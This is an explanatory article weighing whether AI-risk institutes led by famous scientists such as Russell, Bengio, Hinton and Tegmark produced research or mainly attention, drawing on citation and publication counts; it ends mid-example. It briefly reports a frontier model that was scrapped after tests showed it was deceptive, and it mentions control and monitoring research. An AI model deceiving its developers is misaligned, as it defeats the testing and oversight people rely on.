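# Did famous scientists' institutes and laboratories on AI risk produce research or mainly attention?

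## Which famous scientists changed their institutions because of AI risk?

Since the mid-2010s several eminent scientists have changed their work because they fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, opened a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton resigned from Google and Bengio turned his research towards safety. Two years later Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made AI the main subject of his research.

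These scientists have drawn donors, students, journalists and government ministers. People who know the field disagree about how much research has come of it.

### The basic terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio named carelessness, malicious use and loss of control over highly autonomous systems as possible causes. The term excludes harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and nonconsensual pornography. This distinction concerns scale and doesn't settle which problem deserves attention first.

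Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. When the Berkeley centre opened, the example given was a household robot that, when told to clean the bath, might wipe it with a white dress because nobody had told it that a clean dress is worth more than a clean bath. The robot's mistake would come from taking the instruction literally, not from malice, and a more capable machine with the same flaw could do far more damage.

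Russell has since come to regret the term "alignment", which he began using in 2014, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). The article is a Ukrainian account of The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, an October 2026 interview in which Russell commented on OpenAI's decision to scrap a model it had meant to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. He regrets the term because people took it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers out of reach. He objects to the idea that anyone could write down a powerful system's goal completely and correctly in advance and then leave the machine to pursue it.

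OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of the scientists in question work outside these companies, so their findings about alignment must reach the frontier developers before they can affect the systems that worry the scientists most.

### Who counts

This section covers scientists who were already eminent when they founded an institute, redirected a laboratory, or changed or left a post, and who gave AI risk as their reason. It uses declared reasons because outsiders cannot check private ones. Many well-known researchers have also signed open letters about AI, but signatures are not counted here because signing takes much less commitment than an institutional move.

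This section includes only scientists who were eminent before they moved, which helps in interpreting the attention they received afterward. A Turing laureate would receive invitations and press calls whatever he did next, so the move cannot account for all the later attention.

The rule also leaves out some people who suffered professionally for their views on AI. Timnit Gebru studied the harms of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) before companies sold them widely. Fortune (2023) described Gebru's 2020 departure from Google as an ouster, and reported that Google forced out Margaret Mitchell, a former leader on its AI ethics team, in the aftermath. Neither left Google to act on catastrophic AI risk. Mitchell appears again below as a critic of Hinton.

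### Four kinds of move

Russell's move took the most conventional form of the four. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley in August 2016. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, provided most of the money, giving $5,555,550 over five years. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, noted that Russell had advocated AI safety research increasingly strongly in the preceding years, so the centre took up a concern he had already voiced. His co-investigators were also established professors, at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan.

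Russell (2023) wrote in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* that the centre aimed to develop the means to "reorient the general thrust" of AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". The makers of such a system should be able to prove that it will work across a wide range of situations, including ones they did not expect. At the launch Russell asked for "cast-iron formal proofs". The centre grew slowly at first. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates its first annual workshop to May 2017 and the arrival of its first research scientist, Andrew Critch, to March 2018.

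Bengio became concerned about AI risk later. By his own account, he gave little thought to the misuse of his work for most of a research career that began in 1986, because the results seemed so far from human abilities. He read Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) before publication and followed the argument, but recalled that he remained basically optimistic. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, changed his mind. Within a month or two he had stopped collecting its failures and begun to revise his forecasts. He had expected human-level AI in decades or centuries, but now gave 90% confidence to a range of 5 to 20 years. He also read more of the safety literature and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) controllable.

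LawZero's official biography, *Yoshua Bengio*, says he decided in 2023 to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic AI risks. TIME's profile from that year, also titled *Yoshua Bengio*, describes him testifying before the US Senate and writing policy papers, but he had not yet begun his intended shift to technical safety research.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit for "safe-by-design" AI, to carry out that research. LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June 2025, with a technical team of just over 15 researchers. It grew out of Mila, the AI institute in Québec that Bengio had also founded. Its central project is Scientist AI, a proposed system that estimates what is true without having goals of its own. It could monitor AI agents that do have goals. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from commercial and government pressure.

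Hinton did not found an institute or laboratory. He left Google in the spring of 2023, after working there part-time for a decade. CNN reported that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI and had no wish to criticise Google. It would be odd to fault him for not producing a laboratory, since he never promised one and his stated aim was to be heard. He also said of his earlier work, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have," which he called "the normal excuse" for having helped to build the technology. This bears on all four men, because if the excuse holds for building AI, it may also hold for making AI safe, and any one founder would then deserve less credit.

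Tegmark's case is the least clear-cut because his change of focus has no exact date. According to his MIT faculty profile, *Max Tegmark*, he spent his first quarter-century as a physicist mainly on cosmology and quantum information, and his main focus is now "the physics of intelligence". If that quarter-century began with his first physics degree, in 1990, the change came around 2015. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Max Tegmark*, lists his popular book on the future of AI, *Life 3.0*, under 2017.

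Max Tegmark gives AI risk as a reason for his MIT group's research, although his MIT profile mentions only an interest in understanding biological and artificial intelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark*, he says he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it beneficial, so his group works on turning opaque neural networks into systems people can understand. The Tegmark AI Safety Group also recruits collaborators who are "concerned about humanity losing control" of AI. Its main subject is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network does what it does. This is enough to count Tegmark among the scientists who changed their institutions because of AI risk, although curiosity was probably also a reason. He also co-founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, but the change considered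 here is the one in his laboratory.

| Scientist | Year | Type of move | Declared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | 2016 | New university centre (CHAI) | Turn AI research towards provably beneficial systems |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023, then 2025 | Redirected research, then a new nonprofit (LawZero) | Reduce catastrophic AI risk; build AI that is safe by design |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | Resignation from Google | Speak freely about the risks of AI |
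| Max Tegmark | Gradual, from about 2015 | Redirected physics laboratory (MIT) | Make neural networks understandable and, eventually, provably safe |

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson also took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left in 2024 and started a company whose stated aim is safe superintelligence.

### What a founder's name is worth

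Donors have been fairly open about paying for reputation. When Open Philanthropy explained its 2016 grant, it wrote that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic as focused as Russell on the risks it cared about. It also called him "an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field". It gave these reasons for backing Russell alongside its reasons for wanting a centre.

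Bengio's standing helps LawZero in a similar way. Its launch announcement introduced him in the first sentence as the world's most-cited AI researcher and a Turing Award winner, before describing what the organisation would do. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* said that his credentials make his concerns hard to dismiss as uninformed alarmism.

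Governments have followed with much larger sums. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, although the organisation was designed to resist government pressure. It is harder to establish how much Bengio's fame mattered here. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, who praised "homegrown innovation like Scientist AI" and spoke of strengthening the country's own AI capacity. His argument is about industrial policy as much as safety, and he could have made it about a less famous Canadian, though it is unclear whether a less famous Canadian would have got the meeting.

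The donors also overlap. Open Philanthropy supported both CHAI and LawZero. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs, funded Russell's research before CHAI opened and LawZero as it was starting. Backing from several of these names is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups behind it are not judging independently.

This matters more because safety research has little money to spare. *Managing AI Risks*, a position paper from October 2023, said that vast resources were going into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe. A grant to a famous founder might otherwise have gone to an unknown researcher with a better idea, or it may be money that nobody would have given to safety research without the founder.

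### Research or headlines

One answer is that prestige led to serious research. Open Philanthropy argued in 2016 that a centre at a major university would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it. It would also let committed researchers spend more time on the subject and help establish the field securely within mainstream computer science. Open Philanthropy added that, on its reading of the history, new academic centres are a very common part of successful attempts to build a field.

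Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of the grantmaker's technical advisers. Those are reasonable things to forecast for a young centre, but it could achieve both without having discovered anything.

Russell thinks his centre has gone well beyond that. In his 2023 progress report he wrote that CHAI "continues to produce essential research", and gave the example of a way to beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy so silly that no human player would fall for it. He is an interested party, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

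Kyunghyun Cho comes closest to the opposite view, that prestige brought headlines while the useful work went on elsewhere. Cho, a New York University professor known for early work on machine translation by neural networks, once worked under Bengio and says he has immense respect for both Bengio and Hinton. In a 2023 interview with VentureBeat, he objected to what he called the "hero scientist narrative". He argued that machine learning has always advanced through the work of thousands of people over decades, and that press coverage misrepresents this by returning to the same two names. He noted that the organisers of open letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top. He also said that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room", meaning that it crowded out discussion of both the harms AI was already doing and the benefits it could already bring. He preferred small, tangible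 gains, and was spending half his time on drug and antibody design at the biotechnology company Genentech.

The same interview contains a small example of how coverage of heroes can misreport them. VentureBeat's interviewer told Cho that Bengio had said he felt "lost" and somewhat regretful about his life's work. Bengio later wrote that "lost" came from a BBC headline of 31 May 2023 and that he had never said it to the BBC or anyone else. He had described how emotionally difficult it was to change his mind about whether his research was doing good.

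Mitchell made a narrower and angrier criticism. She told Fortune that Hinton had kept silent while he held a position of power at Google, notably after Gebru's removal, and that he was now "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and abuse "to worry about something farther off". In her view, less prominent people had been warning about AI for years, and Hinton's resignation drew attention to a different problem.

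Cho was talking about letters, Senate hearings and the press, two years before LawZero existed, and Mitchell was talking about Hinton, so neither critic was judging the institutes' research. Their remarks make a good case that attention went to a few people and to one kind of risk. To show that the institutes produced little besides attention, one would have to examine their papers and former students, and ask whether the same work would have appeared without the institutes.

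Cho and Open Philanthropy may disagree less than they seem to. Cho says that science is the work of many people, and Open Philanthropy hoped that Russell's name would help recruit them. Russell's report for the year to April 2023 offers some support for both views. Student researchers at CHAI published 32 papers, and Russell's invited talks and media appearances numbered in the hundreds.

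## How can research be told apart from attention, and what do the counts show?

The counts of student papers, talks and media appearances in Russell's report don't mean much alone. A paper can report a discovery, rework an old idea or comment on the news, and each takes up one line in a publication list. Talks and media appearances range from presenting a new proof to specialists to giving a television interview. It makes sense to judge whether each piece of work is research before counting.

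### Four tests for a result

Here a substantive result means a finding, proof or method on safety that passes four tests:

1. It could have been wrong. An experiment might have come out the other way, or a proof might have had a hole in it.
2. It comes with evidence or a proof that other people can check.
3. People outside the group that made it use it, for instance by building on the method or by changing how they test a model.
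4. It bears on catastrophic risk, so that anyone who accepts it has some reason to think differently about the danger or about how to reduce it.

Plenty of good AI research, such as work on bias in lending software, fails the fourth test. The third test takes the longest to apply because outsiders often need a year or more to adopt a method, which puts a young organisation like LawZero at a disadvantage.

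A method that OpenAI researchers led by Long Ouyang published in 2022 passes all four tests. They asked people to rank several of a language model's answers to the same request, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and then trained the language model to give answers that the second model scored highly. The method could have failed, but judges preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the untreated GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Outsiders took the method up widely. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) puts the paper's citations at 13,000. The method bears on catastrophic risk because it is a way to make a model do what people intend, and the worried scientists fear that such methods will fail on stronger systems. Some safety researchers hold it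 against the method that it also made chatbots easier to sell, but the fourth test doesn't measure whether a result made the world safer on balance.

The one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023 is clearly not research. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and politicians soon quoted it. The statement is about catastrophic risk, but it is a recommendation, so no experiment could refute it, and it came with no evidence. Its organisers wanted attention for a cause and got it, which may have been more valuable than many papers.

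The International AI Safety Report is harder to classify. Governments commissioned this survey of the evidence on AI's abilities and dangers after a 2023 summit in England, and Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Officials use the report, much of it concerns catastrophic risk, and it cites evidence throughout. The first test is difficult to apply because, although a survey can contain mistakes, nearly every finding in this one comes from other people, who had already taken the risk of being wrong.

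Some counts would still include the report as research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, keeps one of the largest databases of safety research, and ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* classes review papers and analytic commentary as "research". That rule is reasonable for mapping a field but poor for finding out what a particular scientist discovered, so the report counts here as synthesis, not as a new finding. It is still more than mere attention, since somebody had to read and judge the underlying studies. A survey could pass all four tests if its authors pooled data from many studies and found an effect that no single study had shown.

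### Counting papers and sharing the credit

Applying four tests to thousands of papers would take too long, so people count papers instead. The simplest method gives an institution one point for every paper with at least one author there. This rewards splitting one piece of work into three papers. It also counts joint work several times, because a paper with authors at Berkeley, MIT and Google earns a full point for each institution.

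Fractional counting corrects the second fault by giving each institution credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. Strauss and colleagues report that this correction shrank their sample by about two-fifths.

The method assumes that all authors did equal work, which is rarely true in machine learning, where the first author usually does most of it and the last often supervises. It also needs a rule for people with two employers. Strauss and colleagues counted only one affiliation per author and chose an institution they were studying whenever the author had one, which favours those institutions.

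Other people divide credit for a paper equally among institutions, however many authors each has. If nine authors come from Berkeley and one from Google DeepMind, dividing by author gives Berkeley 0.9 of a paper, while dividing by institution gives it 0.5. Both methods are called fractional counting, so two published totals for the same centre can differ a good deal even if both are correct.

Citations are an attempt to measure use. Older papers have had longer to collect them, and large fields hand out more of them than small ones. The usual remedy is to divide a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year, so that a score of 1 is ordinary and a score of 3 means three times the average. *The art of sharing* mentions corrections of this kind, along with a fractional version of the h-index. (A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20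 citations each. The fractional version divides the citations among co-authors first.)

A paper's citation score depends on which field it is compared with. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, reports that the average AI safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. A safety paper with 28 citations is therefore average among safety papers but has 1.75 times the average for AI papers, though a proper calculation would also compare papers from the same year. Scores for very new papers are also unreliable, because the average for their year is close to zero and a few citations can produce a very high score.

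People also cite work to attack it or to be polite. Code can provide a more direct measure of use. *GitScholar* (2026) compares the citations of AI papers with the "stars" that programmers give to the accompanying software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stars tracked later citations fairly reliably at both the low and the high end. Likes and other engagement on Twitter tracked them only weakly, even after the researchers removed the 30 most active bot accounts and dropped papers with no likes. A star is some sign that an outsider found the work useful, which is close to the third test. But a theorem has no code to star, so the measure would undervalue the kind of formal proof that Russell asked for when CHAI opened.

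### Famous for being famous

If citations stand for research and followers stand for fame, it is tempting to divide one by the other. Hall (2014), in *The Kardashian index*, did this half as a joke. Neil Hall, a genomics researcher at the University of Liverpool, worried that some scientists had become famous for being famous, and named the measure after Kim Kardashian, who in his view had managed the same thing outside science. He picked 40 scientists on Twitter, compared their followers with their citations, and fitted a curve:

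F = 43.3 × C^0.32

Here C is a scientist's number of citations and F is the number of followers the curve predicts. The index K is the actual number of followers divided by the predicted number:

K = actual followers / (43.3 × C^0.32)

Hall proposed calling anyone with a K above 5 a "Science Kardashian" and advised such people to get off Twitter and write some papers.

The formula predicts a scientist's followers by raising their citation count, C, to the power 0.32 and multiplying by 43.3. Because the exponent is far below 1, predicted followers rise much more slowly than citations, so ten times the citations predict only about twice the followers (10^0.32 is 2.09). A scientist with 100 citations should have about 190 followers, and one with 10,000 should have about 830. For a million citations, C^0.32 is about 83.2, which gives about 3,600 followers, and the scientist counts as a Kardashian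 at 18,000, five times the prediction.

Almost any scientist the public has heard of will have a K above 5, because someone with 100,000 followers would need more than 200 million citations to bring it down to that level. The index therefore puts a Turing laureate with decades of important work in the same category as a television pundit with none. It also misses attention outside Twitter, so a scientist who gives interviews every week but has no Twitter account scores zero.

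Hall described his sample as "randomish" and the exercise as "a bit of fun", and asked readers not to take it as typical of his rigour. *A critical evaluation of science outreach via social media* called such an index counterproductive and full of methodological problems. Hall also noticed that 11 of the 14 women in his small sample had fewer followers than the curve predicted, and only one had a highly inflated following. A scientist's follower count may therefore depend as much on whether other people notice them as on whether they seek attention.

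Research on climate change offers a sounder design. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* compares climate scientists with "contrarians" by counting each person's media articles, publications and citations, then calculating media articles per publication and per citation. It also ranks the people in each group by media coverage and compares those of equal rank, so that a few celebrities can't account for the whole difference. The contrarians were consistently more visible.

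A similar study for AI would match Bengio or Russell with equally cited computer scientists who didn't start an institute or laboratory. Unlike Hall's curve, it would show whether starting one brought unusual coverage for a scientist of that standing, but it wouldn't show whether the papers were any good.

### Coverage brings citations

All of these ratios are valid only if citations measure research independently of fame. A 1978 strike at The New York Times let researchers test whether they do.

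A university press release, UCSD (1991), describes a study by David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, and three collaborators. They compared New England Journal of Medicine articles that The Times had covered in 1979 with articles of the same category, in the same issue, that it had not. The covered articles received 73% more citations in the first year and significantly more in each of the ten years after publication.

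That could simply mean that the newspaper's reporters were good at spotting important research. The strike helped to test this explanation. For three months The Times kept preparing a reduced "edition of record", and its journalists still picked out medical articles, but it sold no copies to the public. If the explanation were right, the articles chosen during the strike should have drawn extra citations too. Phillips concluded from the strike comparison that it was wrong and that publicity itself raised an article's impact.

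The design is lovely, but the sample is small. Three months of a weekly journal come to about a dozen issues, and only a few articles in each would have interested a newspaper, so the study could easily miss a real difference. *How open science helps researchers succeed* calls the study small and quasi-experimental and treats the evidence as tentative. It also notes a 2003 study that also found higher citation rates for articles with media coverage.

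Later experiments with social media have found smaller effects. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), Branch, Côté and colleagues tweeted from their own accounts, which had about 15,000 followers on average. Each of 11 scientists chose a journal. Every month for ten months, five recent articles were drawn at random from it, and the scientist tweeted about one and not the other four, which gave 110 promoted articles and 440 controls. In the journals with download figures, people downloaded the promoted articles almost four times as often on the day of the tweet. Three years later, those articles had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, differences small enough to be due to chance.

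Heavier promotion may increase citations more. Branch and colleagues describe an earlier trial at the headache journal Cephalalgia, which promoted 24 papers with press releases, graphics, blogs and social media and did not promote another 24. After two years, the promoted papers had 17% and 19% more citations in two databases, differences that were only just statistically significant. In a third database they had 11% more, which was not statistically significant.

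The gap looks much larger in AI itself. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied more than 8,000 papers that popular machine-learning accounts had shared on Twitter between 2018 and 2023, and matched them with similar papers on nine characteristics. The shared papers had two to three times the median citations. They attribute the difference partly to the sharing. But influencers presumably share papers they think are good, and matching on nine characteristics can't fully account for quality, so the randomised trials are better evidence of whether sharing causes citations.

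But those trials dealt with fish, corals and headaches, and with accounts of modest reach. Evening news coverage of a Turing laureate is more like coverage in The Times than like a fisheries scientist's tweet. Fame probably adds to the citations of papers by Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Tegmark, but nobody knows how much. If the 73% increase applied exactly to these papers, one with 173 citations would have had 100 without the coverage.

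The other 73 citations can still reflect real use. Some come from researchers who learned of the paper from a newspaper and then built on it, which meets the third test. Citations that come from publicity become misleading when someone treats the gap between a famous author's total and an unknown author's as a difference in quality.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

The fullest recent count of safety papers, from 2026, covers every paper accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used titles and abstracts to sort the 55,794 papers into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety.

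| Year | On safety | Safety share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Papers from 2025 and 2026 make up three-quarters of the total, and papers from 2019 to 2022 only about 5%, so an all-time ranking of institutions mostly shows who was active in the last two years. This puts CHAI, which opened in 2016, at a disadvantage, because a paper from 2019 counts the same as one of the 999 papers from 2026, even though it was one of only nine safety papers at these conferences that year.

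To find out who had done the work, the compilers ran a second search through the full texts for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They had a language model check whether each name was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. About 600 papers had a confirmed link. The compilers assigned each of these one primary organisation, the one that had presumably led the work. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors, had the most papers with 48, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

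If any affiliation counts, the order changes completely, with Google DeepMind at 107 papers, OpenAI at 74 and Anthropic at 51. The compilers warned that their classifier had been lenient towards organisations other than companies. It sometimes made Mila the primary organisation for papers that Mila members had only co-authored or mentored, but did not do the same for DeepMind or Anthropic. Mila's second place therefore partly reflects how papers were credited. Training programmes also had an advantage, since they were credited if the acknowledgments mentioned them.

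CHAI was not in the top three, so by this count it led at most 42 of the papers. That figure is not directly comparable with Russell's 32 student papers in a single year. Students also publish in journals and at other conferences, on subjects that the classifier may not label as safety, and another organisation may have led a paper that a CHAI student co-wrote. The organisation search also missed an estimated 10% of affiliations.

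Counting conference papers also misses much safety research, which appears only as preprints, workshop papers, reports or blog posts. This probably explains why the compilers found just nine papers on control, the study of how to get safe work out of a model that may be trying to misbehave, compared with 657 on interpretability.

They did not score papers for their relevance to existential risk, because language models were bad at judging it and even people could disagree. So the count omits the fourth test and relies on the conferences' reviewers to have applied the first two.

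### Other definitions, other totals

An older bibliography shows how much the definition matters. It covered research from 2016 to 2020 and included only papers motivated by concern about the safety of very powerful AI. These could come from any journal or conference, or be unpublished manuscripts. For 2019 it listed 73 technical safety papers from safety organisations alone, while the conference count has nine in total. Its compilers named CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as the four largest contributors to technical safety research.

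However, a list that starts from safety organisations will make them look better than they should. One critic pointed out that the bibliography included a paper by Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, with co-authors at DeepMind. It left out another paper from the same year with the same first author, four times the citations and no DeepMind co-authors. The compilers then added the missing paper. If a famous institute's name helps a paper get noticed in this way, its members' papers will enter the lists more easily than equally good papers by unknown researchers.

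In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched a wider set of papers, 102,329 from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. The safety-only papers make up 2.8% of all the papers searched, or 3.4% with those that matched both.

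ETO's count is broader still. Its staff aimed to capture "everything in the ballpark", so they trained a machine-learning model to find safety articles among hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. They warned that it sometimes picks the wrong ones. The conference classification has hundreds of safety papers, while ETO's model found about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research.

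ETO's current table covers 2019 to 2024 and counts each article in full for every institution with at least one author on it. These are the five universities with the most articles. The last column shows how many of their articles were in the most-cited 10% of safety articles for their year.

| University | Safety articles | Citations per article | Among the most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | 126 |
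| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 | 145 |
| MIT | 452 | 73.5 | 86 |
| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 | 93 |
| Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 |

About 21% of Berkeley's safety articles reached the most-cited tenth, twice what an even spread would give. Stanford's share is also 21%, and the shares at MIT and Carnegie Mellon are about 19%. Tsinghua has a lower average but the highest share, 25%. On this evidence Berkeley looks like a strong American computer science department, which it already was before CHAI opened, so the table doesn't count in CHAI's favour. It doesn't count against CHAI either, because a centre could do excellent work without changing a figure for the whole university.

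### Companies and universities

The universities look much weaker beside the frontier developers. Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, a category that includes problems such as bias as well as alignment. Some of their totals for all generative AI, after fractional counting, were:

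| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

OpenAI has nearly twice as many citations as Berkeley from less than a sixth as many papers. Strauss and colleagues found that in safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The companies' lead mostly disappears in number of papers, though Google DeepMind still published more than any single university.

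OpenAI's total should be higher still. The 2022 paper by Ouyang's team, which clearly passed the test above, seems to be missing from the data, except for an earlier version with no citations attached. All its authors worked at OpenAI, so its 13,000 citations would raise the company's total from 17,709 to more than 30,000. Since one missing paper can change a total this much, small differences between universities aren't very meaningful.

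Company papers also gain citations from the companies' products. Researchers use ChatGPT and Claude, and they cite the papers that describe how such models work. These citations reflect real use, but they result from the product as much as from the idea. Strauss and colleagues note that their figures don't account for originality, and that universities often establish the concepts that companies later apply and refine. If CHAI supplied an idea and OpenAI made it work at scale, most of the citations would go to OpenAI.

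Strauss and colleagues believe CHAI had another kind of influence, as one of the centres through which a philosophy focused on existential risk spread into academia. They criticise this philosophy because they think it has drawn research away from the harms of products already in use. Only 6% of the academic papers and 4% of the corporate ones dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. If they're right, CHAI changed what other people chose to study, which a table of papers by institution can't show.

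### Why an institution's count is not its founder's

Bengio founded Mila, but its many professors choose their own subjects, and a safety paper from any of them adds to its count of 46. The count also starts in 2019, four years before Bengio turned to safety and six before LawZero opened, and the leniency towards Mila added papers that its members had only mentored. Bengio may have written some of the 46 and inspired others, but the total doesn't show how many. Strauss and colleagues provide no evidence about Bengio, because the six universities they cover are all in the United States.

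Berkeley's article count is a poor measure of Russell's centre, CHAI, which is a small part of a large university. The 412 articles in the table from ETO, nearly 70 a year, come from every department whose work the classifier labelled as safety. Many of their authors would have been at Berkeley without CHAI. The total also omits CHAI papers written entirely by co-investigators at Cornell or Michigan. MIT's 452 articles likewise come from many groups besides Tegmark's.

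Counting only papers that carry the founder's name fixes part of this, but it gives no credit to a founder who raises the money, recruits the students and suggests the problem without becoming an author. In the 2026 count, which does record funders, 120 safety papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy and eight acknowledge Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. But an acknowledgment doesn't show whether the money made the paper possible or paid for a conference trip. Authorship can overstate a founder's contribution just as badly. If Bengio is one of ten authors, fractional counting credits him with a tenth of the paper whether he had the idea or read the last draft.

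## What has Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley discovered?

Publication counts are a poor measure of CHAI itself, so the fairest way to judge the centre is to examine its results one at a time.

Most of the centre's discoveries grew out of one proposal. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, engineers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. The centre, known as CHAI, wants to replace this with machines whose only objective is to help people get what they want. Such a machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns about it from how they behave. A smaller part of the centre's work looks for hidden flaws in existing systems.

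### People and money

Open Philanthropy's first grant came to about $1.1 million a year. By September 2020, CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and five staff (Russell 2020, *Progress Report*). Gifts from organisations and individuals paid for most of this. Russell (2022, *Progress Report*) repeated those totals word for word but also announced eight new graduate students, so the totals had probably not been updated. In the year to April 2023, the centre added three postdocs and two more graduate students.

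Attendance at CHAI's annual workshop rose from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it was held online, and CHAI counted more than 200 in 2024. Open Philanthropy has remained a funder. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges one of its grants to CHAI, along with money from the US National Science Foundation.

CHAI researchers published 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. But the centre is generous about what it lists. For example, Russell's 2023 report includes a fellow's paper on diagnosing hepatitis B, and lists the paper on beating Go programs twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper.

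### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out CHAI's best-known idea in June, two months before the centre opened. Russell was one of the four authors, all at Berkeley. They called the idea cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, but most people now call it an assistance game.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to develop around 2000, infers what someone wants from what they do. It has two faults as a way to build a helpful machine. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but someone making coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than someone who slows down, explains the steps and points out where the spare beans are.

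The assistance game deals with both faults by treating the person and the machine as two players on the same side. It runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting situation and a value θ (theta), which stands for the person's preferences. The person knows θ. The machine knows only how likely each value is.
2. The person and the machine each choose an action, and each can see what the other does.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, the two actions and θ.
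4. The machine revises its probabilities for θ in the light of what the person did, the situation changes, and play continues.

The aim is to find a pair of strategies that maximises the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Because the machine's reward is the person's reward, both do better when the machine learns θ and the person teaches it, so neither behaviour has to be programmed.

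Hadfield-Menell's team illustrated this with a person who wants some mix of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

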